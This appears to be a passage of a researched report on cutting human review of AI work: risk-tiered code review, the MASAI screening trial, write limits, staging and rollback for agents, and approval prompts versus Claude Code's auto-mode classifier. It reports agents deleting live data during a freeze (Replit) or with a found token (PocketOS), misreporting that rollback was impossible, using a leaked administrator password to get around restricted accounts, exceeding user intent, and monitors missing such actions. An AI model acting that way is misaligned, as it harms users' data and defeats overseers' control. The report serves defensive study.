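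Only one rollback during the experiment involved an incident, and it came from a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had correctly labelled the change high-risk, but the person who reviewed it mistakenly approved it.

Vercel's reviewers seem to have spent some of the time they saved on high-risk changes. Their workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. The share of reviews of high-risk changes that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may have been reading more carefully, or they may have known from the label what to look for. But they still approved 11.9% of high-risk changes with little apparent scrutiny, down only slightly from 12.4%.

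### One radiologist instead of two

Medical screening provides stronger evidence because clinics can follow patients for years to find out what the first check missed. European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system could select the scans that need two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result for 105,915 women in Sweden.

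The trial randomly assigned women to standard reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. Radiologists saw every score. On scans scored 8 or more, they could also display marks around suspicious areas after first reading the scan without them. Nobody ran the AI on the standard group's scans.

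The closest match to an escaped error here is an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. The readings in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
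|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial met its goal of showing that the new method was not much worse.

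Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of radiologists' mistakes, because many tumours are invisible on the earlier scan or grow afterwards. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous scan. If a quarter of interval cancers are misses, an 18% rise in the total could mean a 72% rise in misses. The higher share of cancers found at screening makes that unlikely, but the number of interval cancers alone can't rule it out.

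Tiering worked well here partly because the AI ranked scans very accurately. In Lång and colleagues' earlier analysis of 39,996 women in the AI group, the 7% of scans that scored 10 contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of those scans, and in about one in 5,000 of the scans that scored 7 or less. At Meta, the riskiest 10% of code changes contain about 60% of those that cause incidents. A company whose risk model ranks work less accurately should expect to miss more errors in its low tier than these clinics did.

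The AI's marks and scores probably helped radiologists find more cancers. Tiers alone can't explain the increase, since having one person read a scan instead of two doesn't make a tumour easier to see. A Korean study included in the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* supports this explanation. The detection rate was 13.8% higher with AI support in a programme where only one radiologist reads each scan, so no reader had been removed.

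Without the AI's help, a single reader would probably have missed a few cancers that two readers would have found. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, about 9% of the 5.1 per 1,000 that two readers found in MASAI at that stage. In the AI group, single readers found 36 cancers in 36,815 scans. If second readers had added the same proportion, they would have found three or four more, or about one for every 11,000 additional readings. The true number could be higher, because cancers that the AI scores low may also be the ones a single radiologist is most likely to overlook.

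The trial used one reading centre, one AI system and one brand of scanner, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI over time. The trial ran for less than two years, so radiologists may not yet have become complacent about low scores.

### Other studies of tiered reading in medicine

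In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every scan. In a later Spanish study of 31,301 women, nobody read the scans that the AI rated low-risk, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) reports that this reduced radiologists' reading workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, compared with two radiologists reading every scan.

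But the share of women called back for further tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. About seven more women had to return for each additional cancer found, which moves some of the saved work from radiologists to the clinics that do follow-up tests. In MASAI, callbacks did not rise significantly. The reported Spanish results also don't include interval cancers, which would show how many cancers were in the scans nobody read.

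Most results from routine screening suggest that AI can reduce reading without lowering detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a Danish programme, reading fell by 33.5%, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and callback rates were almost the same. Neither study randomly assigned women, so differences between the groups could explain part of these gains.

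The studies also used AI in very different ways. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, for example, AI replaced one of the two radiologists for every scan instead of choosing which scans needed both. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average effect across this study, MASAI and the Korean one, but advises against using that average because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

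A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a silent trial of Google's AI system on 9,266 cases at 12 British screening sites. The new cases differed enough from the older scans used to test the system that the researchers had to reset its threshold. They could find this out safely because the AI did not affect anyone's care, an advantage Vercel's silent phase shared.

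*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews studies of AI systems that clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. On average, the systems could clear 42.3% of images, but the share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, largely because some studies used groups of patients who were more likely to be ill. The systems correctly identified an average of 97.8% of abnormal images. At that rate, if 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays were abnormal, the AI would wrongly clear about 22 of them. Radiologists also miss abnormalities, often more than the AI does, but nobody looks at the images the AI clears, so there is no second chance to notice what it missed.

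### Comparing the four designs

| Deployment | Comparison group | Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Riskier changes at the same company | Reverts and incidents | The groups were different from the start |
| Meta's additional reviewer | Changes assigned at random | Risk score | The score may fall without preventing incidents |
| Vercel | Low-risk changes that people chose to review | Reverts | Two reverts in total, and no random assignment |
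| MASAI | Women assigned at random | Cancers found and interval cancers | Tiers and AI marks came together |

Random assignment and the choice of outcome matter more here than the number of cases. RADAR has reviewed about 450 times as many changes as Vercel compared, but its results compare low-risk changes with riskier ones, and a larger sample can't correct for that. Vercel's comparison is fairer because both groups had the same risk label. Meta's trial of an additional reviewer used random assignment, so it gives good evidence that the new process changed how people worked, but it doesn't show whether the process led to fewer failures.

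MASAI is the only one of the four that combined random assignment with a count of actual errors, so it gives the best evidence that tiers can reduce checking without letting noticeably more errors through. But it tested going from two readers to one, with AI support for the remaining reader. It doesn't show what happens when nobody reads a scan, let alone when nobody reviews a code change. Most companies already have only one reviewer per change, so MASAI's result doesn't justify removing that reviewer.

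Software companies could test this directly by sending a random half of the changes that qualify to skip review to a human reviewer, then counting reverts and incidents in both halves. If 0.4% of reviewed changes end in a revert, a company would need about 5,800 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that skipping review doubles the rate. Vercel's experiment had 1,184 low-risk changes in total. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could gather enough within days. Measuring the effect on incidents would take many more changes because incidents are rarer than reverts. At six minutes each, reviewing 5,800 changes would take 580 hours, compared with about 33,000 hours for all the changes that RADAR has merged.

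## Restricting what AI agents can change in live systems

Meta and Vercel could let code changes through unreviewed partly because engineers can revert a bad one. An agent that works directly on a live database or file store may make changes that can't be undone. Write limits can make it safe to check less beforehand because they reduce the harm an agent's errors do, even though they don't make the agent more accurate.

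### Why a reversible write needs less checking first

In the earlier break-even example, a $6 check is worth paying for only if an error would cost more than $500. Being able to undo writes lowers the average cost of an error. Suppose a wrong write costs $5,000 if nobody reverses it and $50 if somebody restores the old data in time. If people notice and undo 95% of such errors, the average loss is about $300, and the write can go ahead without a check. If they undo only 90%, the average loss is $545, and the check is worth paying for again. The saving therefore depends on somebody noticing the error while the old data still exists.

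*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a system's earlier state exactly. The system must have recorded that state in full, whoever made the change must already have the authority to reverse it, and no one outside the system can have seen the change or acted on it.

Sent messages, payments and disclosed data fail the third condition. People who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted, and a refund doesn't cancel an overdraft fee that the payment caused. An agent can still prepare such actions, and a delay before they take effect gives a test or a person time to stop a wrong one. For example, outgoing email can wait ten minutes in an outbox, or all payments can leave in one batch at five o'clock.

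Payments can also go out twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated business services in which a write succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. The agents completed 83.5% of trials under normal conditions, but they recovered from the lost confirmation in only 46.7% of those completed trials. When the software simply retried, it duplicated a write in 53% of trials.

The receiving system can prevent this if each request carries a unique key that lets it recognise and ignore repeats. In a later test with two commercial models, recovery was 33% when only some services recognised the keys and 97% when all did, with no duplicates.

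Classifying actions as reversible does not on its own reduce the number of approval checks. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs and found that their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separated reading from writing. An organisation can drop the check on an action only after somebody has built and tested a way to undo it.

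### Read-only access and narrow credentials

Read-only access is the strictest limit. The agent can search, compare and report, but a person has to enter every change. The database itself should enforce the limit, because a query that starts with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still call a function that changes data.

Read-only access doesn't prevent disclosure. An agent that has read confidential data can leak it through the web address it requests next. Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 successful attacks in their recordings to a particular action. Their software would have paused all 29, while the read/write rule would have paused 18. The software would have paused the other 11 only because it treats web visits as possible leaks.

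A looser limit is to give the agent a credential (a password or access token) that allows only certain actions on one table or folder. Folder limits can block legitimate work. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave several coding agents 112 routine file tasks, some of which needed files outside the project folder. Gemini CLI completed only 75%, mostly because its built-in policy blocked access to those files. Claude Code, which asked for permission instead, completed 98%.

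*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested database credentials in 9,468 trials. Small language models did routine tasks that contained a hazard, such as freeing disk space or clearing out test data. In some trials they used the database's default account, which often had full administrator rights. In others they used a restricted account that, on most databases, could delete rows but not whole tables. The table shows how often protected data was permanently lost. Each figure is based on 432 trials.

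| Database | Any protected data, default account | Any protected data, restricted account | Original records, default account | Original records, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |

The first two columns of figures include a backup copy stored next to the live data. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restricted account mainly stopped agents from deleting that copy. It barely reduced the loss of original records, because most were lost through row deletions, which the account still allowed. In the disk-space task, when the database blocked the agent from deleting or emptying a table, the agent then deleted rows from it in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

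On Valkey and Kafka, the restricted account could not run the commands that had done nearly all the damage, such as the one that empties a whole database. Valkey's default figure is partly an artefact of the test setup, because the researchers had put the live data in the database where every connection starts.

On simple tasks, success fell by at most nine percentage points on any database when agents had restricted accounts, and no difference was statistically significant. But the accounts blocked changes to a table's structure even when the user had asked for them, and some agents then looked for ways around the restriction. Kaya and colleagues had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents with restricted accounts saw it in 106 trials and used it in 24, mostly to make a requested change that their own account didn't allow.

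The main models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, so leading agents may have very different error rates. Each account's permissions do not depend on the model.

Limits like these also make agents less useful. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM. The developers often controlled risk by reducing the autonomy that made their agents valuable, and they lacked reliable ways to tell whether the controls worked.

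### Staging areas, copies and dry runs

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a staging area that keeps an agent's file changes separate from the originals. The agent works as if its changes were real. After each command, it sees which files changed and can go back a step. The agent cannot commit its own work, so at the end the user reviews the net result and either commits it to the original files or discards it.

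The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal, but the changes were still in staging, where a user could reject them.

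No users took part, so the test doesn't show how many would have rejected them. In one of the three, an installation script had overwritten the project's settings with plausible defaults, which a hurried reviewer might also accept. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code.

On the 112 routine tasks, YoloFS cut interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and the success rate was 99% instead of 98%. It still asks before the agent opens files outside the project, because nobody can undo reading a secret.

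Other safeguards are weaker because they check the command rather than its effect. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. A filter that blocks the usual delete command, for instance, doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file with a short Python program. Sandboxes, which confine a program to certain files, leave those files unprotected and often block legitimate work, so users turn them off. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

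An agent can run its changes on a complete copy or branch of a database and test the result. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times more branches than people did and performed 50 times more rollbacks. *BranchBench* (2026) describes agents that fork a database into several versions, discard most of them and merge the best one back.

Current databases handle this poorly. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) tested five systems, and none completed the paper's benchmark. Many took seconds or minutes to create a branch, and Neon needed 43 times more storage under one workload. But the paper is concerned with agents that try hundreds or thousands of alternatives, while correcting a customer list takes one branch. For that task, the bigger difficulties are that the live data keeps changing while the agent works on the copy, and that the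 copy of customer data must also be protected.

A dry run lists what a command would change without changing it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes a similar feature at Railway, a cloud-hosting company. Railway collects proposed changes to a customer's setup in a list and applies none of them until the customer deploys them. A dry run takes little effort and exposes a wrong target or a suspiciously large number of changes. It may miss side effects, such as an email that the real command triggers, and it helps only if someone reads the list.

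### Transactions, delayed deletion and daily caps

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The program can roll back all the changes until it commits the transaction. This prevents half-finished writes, which agents repair badly. When Sah and colleagues interrupted four workflows partway through a write, retrying never repaired them. Checking the system's state before retrying worked in 26% of trials, and the successful trials were all in one workflow.

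The protection that rollback gives varies between databases. Kaya and colleagues started a transaction, deleted a table and rolled back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB could not because they commit automatically before deleting a table. A long transaction can also make other users wait for the records it has locked.

A database transaction can't cover a booking on another company's website. Some agent designs therefore prepare an action to undo each step, such as cancelling a booking, and run these actions in reverse order if a later step fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes one such system, SagaLLM, and objects that people can audit the rollback only after it has run.

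Undo logs save the old version of each file before the agent changes it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose users can reverse its latest file operation with one command. The log misses files that other programs change while the agent works, so the agent also keeps snapshots of the whole project.

Delayed deletion hides data immediately and erases it later. By default, the ClickHouse database keeps a deleted table for eight minutes, and Cassandra saves a snapshot before anyone deletes or empties a table. In Kaya and colleagues' trials, Cassandra's snapshots reversed 82 of 83 losses. The remaining loss came from an agent overwriting values, which a safeguard against deletion doesn't cover. On ClickHouse, 33 of 83 losses were permanent even though the researchers attempted recovery within seconds, because the delay doesn't apply to deleted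 rows.

Delaying deletion takes up storage and can confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, saw deleted storage still listed, thought the deletion had failed, and kept repeating it. An agent could easily make the same mistake.

A daily cap is the loosest limit, since every write below it takes effect immediately. Meta's caps on its prepared instructions for agents work this way. If the cap is 500 records a day and people notice an error after three days, an agent can damage at most 1,500 records. The cap should count records rather than commands, because a single command can delete a whole table. A job on 5,000 records would take ten days under this cap, so large jobs suit a staging area better.

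### Correcting 5,000 customer records

Suppose the hypothetical water company finds 5,000 customer records whose postcode doesn't match the street in a national address file, and wants an agent to correct them. One change of address was in tier 2 of the company's scheme, but 5,000 together affect enough customers for tier 3, so a named person has to check the job before it takes effect. The job could run like this:

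1. **Request.** A manager lists the 5,000 records and names the one field that may change. Software issues a credential that expires after a day. It lets the agent read the customer table and the address file, and write only to a staging table.
2. **Proposals.** For each record, the agent enters the old postcode, the new one and the line of the address file that supports it.
3. **Automatic tests.** A program confirms that each record is on the manager's list and appears once, that the old postcode matches the live one, and that the new postcode belongs to that street in the address file. Of the 5,000 proposals, 4,880 pass. The other 120 go to a clerk.
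4. **Sample.** The named person compares a random 300 of the 4,880 with the address file and finds no errors. If that person would have spotted any error, this shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the proposals, or 49 records, depart from the file. A single error would send the whole batch back.
5. **Commit.** A separate program, which the agent can't control, saves the old postcodes where the agent can't reach them. It changes 100 records in one transaction and the other 4,780 the next day. It skips any record whose postcode has changed since the agent read it, which happens to 12 customers who have moved. If a transaction would change a record or field outside the approved list, the program rolls it back.

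At two minutes per record, the sample and the 120 failures take 14 hours of checking, compared with 167 hours for all 5,000.

Two weeks later, a customer complains. The address file had the wrong postcode for one new street, so the agent had replaced 40 correct postcodes with wrong ones. There was about a 92% chance that the sample included at least one of them, but any that it included looked right because the reader checked them against the same file. Comparing part of the sample with another source, such as customers' own letters, could have exposed the error.

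The water company now has to undo 40 postcode changes without losing later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of undo on files that a colleague had edited after the agent did. Restoring the whole earlier version erased the colleague's edits in all eight cases. In their database tests, they restored an old value only if the agent's value was still there, and the later edits survived. With the same rule, the company restores 37 postcodes and leaves the three that staff have corrected by hand. It can't take back the bills it has posted to the wrong addresses, so it should have held them until it had checked the batch against a second source.

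### Three incidents in which agents deleted live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes. Kaya and colleagues recount that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback restored the data. The agent still had write access during the freeze. Read-only credentials or a separate copy of the database for development would have protected the live data.

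In February 2026, a coding agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club. Kaya and colleagues report that it ran a command to destroy everything listed in an out-of-date file, which deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. Anyone who read the output of a dry run would have seen that the command would destroy the database. A credential without permission to delete databases would have blocked the deletion even if nobody had checked.

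The best-documented case of 2026 happened in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Techzine reports that, according to founder Jer Crane, the coding agent Cursor was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. The agent found another access token and used it to delete the storage that held the live database. Euronews (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours.

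Abdelwahab describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, which hosted the database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Techzine reports that the agent also deleted all available backups, but Abdelwahab says the backups only appeared to be unavailable, and Railway recovered the data.

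A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the interface now has the same delay as the dashboard. The lack of a delay could hurt any customer, whether or not they used an agent. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told a customer whose storage had disappeared on 13 April that deletion through the interface was immediate and permanent.

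Each of these case reports shows how one measure could have interrupted one chain of events, but not how often agents with the same access do damage or how many losses Railway's new delay has prevented.

In all three cases, the data was recovered from a system the agent couldn't reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping backups out of the agent's reach and notes that a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't remove any of its abilities. In Kaya and colleagues' trials with default accounts, more than half the losses affected only the backup copy stored beside the live data.

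The researchers also ran scripted mistakes on four databases, with no AI involved. Without a backup, 68 of 80 mistakes caused permanent loss, but none did with the minimum backup that each database's makers recommend. The researchers took those backups just before the mistakes, so a real restoration could still lose the work done since the last backup. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that one mistake had created survived the restoration, and staff would have to remove it by hand.

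To restore the right data, people need to know what the agent changed, but the agent's own report is unreliable. In at least a fifth of the trials where the agent caused damage, it left no usable account of the damage, usually because it ran out of turns before reporting. A program that compares the data before and after the job lists the changes more reliably.

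## When to ask a person for approval

Credentials and staging areas can't rule out every harmful write, because some jobs require an agent to delete records or change a live system. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt. Before each such action, the agent shows a person the proposed command and waits for them to allow or reject it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026.

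### What people do with hundreds of prompts

Answering one approval prompt takes a few seconds, but a long job can produce hundreds. People gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users accepted 93% of prompts at the time of that article and 97% by August 2026.

If only 1% of prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. People's accounts of their own habits are better evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share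 is probably higher, since few people like to admit it.

Many users bypass approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands skip the prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Zhong and colleagues found that user review played a part in 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For instance, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that file contains.

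### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in people who look for tumours, weapons and machine faults. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast-screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital were found by all six. The radiologists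 knew that the second reading was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from other objects or because they become more willing to answer "nothing there". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people demanded far more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. Professionals did no better than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that the average shift is somewhat exaggerated.

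The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. People may learn the same thing from approval prompts, since clicking "allow" is nearly always harmless. People also miss targets when their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses in an experiment with 60 people to this.

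*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* confirms that people also become less vigilant when automation usually works. A failure can restore their attention, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those who missed a defect often felt very confident about the work.

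### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Most of this research concerns images and instruments, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of approval prompts that compared people with the company's automatic alternative.

In Claude Code's auto mode, software decides which actions may go ahead. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. Most other actions, such as running commands, go to a classifier. This is a language model that checks whether an action is destructive, irreversible or outside what the user authorised. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to allow a bad action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to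 asking the user for approval.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in a routine prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same dangerous commands to auto mode. The table is calculated from the totals Anthropic published.

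| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may explain the decline, but it can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts.

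People also added very little to the classifier. They blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to review every prompt.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and an agent that rarely interrupts its users is a more attractive product. The testers also had little reason to worry about what they approved, because they were working on someone else's code in an environment built for a study. An engineer with a live customer database would surely be more careful, but would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode.

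A more serious limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. Many harmful actions look ordinary and are wrong only because the user didn't want them. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user intended. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

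That version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Its fast first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer needless interruptions.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from an independent test. The test gave three coding agents tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded whether each product's automatic checker approved actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 such actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's 93%. Claude Code's checker also blocked 37% of the authorised actions in these tasks. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files, the agent chose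 a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

The checkers often lacked the information they needed to recognise an unauthorised action. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that named the permitted owner, environment and software component. On the same actions, the three checkers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, so a real user would probably leave something out, but writing one sentence at the start of a job still takes far less effort than answering a hundred approval prompts.

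Yang and colleagues didn't test people. A user who reads the approval prompt would have an advantage over software, because they know whose files they meant even if they didn't specify this in their request. The 1,053 testers couldn't use such knowledge, because the dangerous command was unrelated to anything they wanted.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded them for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also depends on how often sessions in each mode are flagged. If, for example, the systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000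 auto sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 7.2 per 100,000 sessions compared with 6.3.

There is good evidence that a classifier stops obviously destructive commands better than a person clicking through prompts, but the evidence doesn't show that a classifier beats an attentive expert. Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. For other work, auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in newer versions.

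### Asking less often, and sometimes not at all

Cutting the number of prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

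| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, at every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own standing rules | 10.9 | About 40% |

People did much better here than in Anthropic's study. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Even so, people who saw every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones.

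In the second row, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three necessary ones, but people then approved 46% of the unrequested actions it showed them. If the software had blocked every flagged action, it would have stopped all seven, but it would also have held up the three necessary ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue, concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Yan's result suggests that even this may not be enough when it is so easy to click "allow".

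The software should therefore block some actions without asking the user. Auto mode's hard denials, for example, block sending code or passwords to an outside service. To do this anyway, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, which is much harder to do by reflex than approving a prompt. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order in which the software applies the bans first, then allows low-risk actions, and asks a person only about what is left.

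Users can't be relied on to write the bans. In Yan's third group, each person set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and 90% of the unrequested actions that went ahead did so because someone approved them at a prompt. The few "never" rules stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered. Yan assigned some people to this group separately to fill it, so its low overall score is less certain than the other two groups' scores. An organisation can set such bans for everyone and enforce them with restricted credentials.

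### Asking about plans and showing what will change

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of single actions. Users see a plan before the work starts, while they are still thinking about the goal, and it is long enough to show where the agent has misunderstood. These rates don't measure how many errors people catch, though. Someone may reject a safe plan to get a simpler design, and many single actions are part of a plan the user has already approved.

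Approving a plan also doesn't bind the agent to it, so software should compare each action with the plan and block any that don't fit. Asking for approval again partway through a long job may help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end.

The approval prompts that remain should describe the effects of the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show one line of raw command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action alone may not contain the information needed to judge it. A command to email a spreadsheet looks harmless unless the person approving it knows that the agent filled the spreadsheet with customers' bank details two steps earlier.

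At the water company, a useful prompt might read: "Delete 4,212 rows from the live customer table. Your request covered 40. The last backup is nine hours old." The first number can come from a dry run and the second from the request. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action is reversible, since 76.6% of their respondents said they check writes, deletions and requests for higher privileges more carefully. Yan's clear descriptions didn't stop people from approving unrequested actions, so better wording should supplement the bans.

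### The argument that agents wear down their overseers
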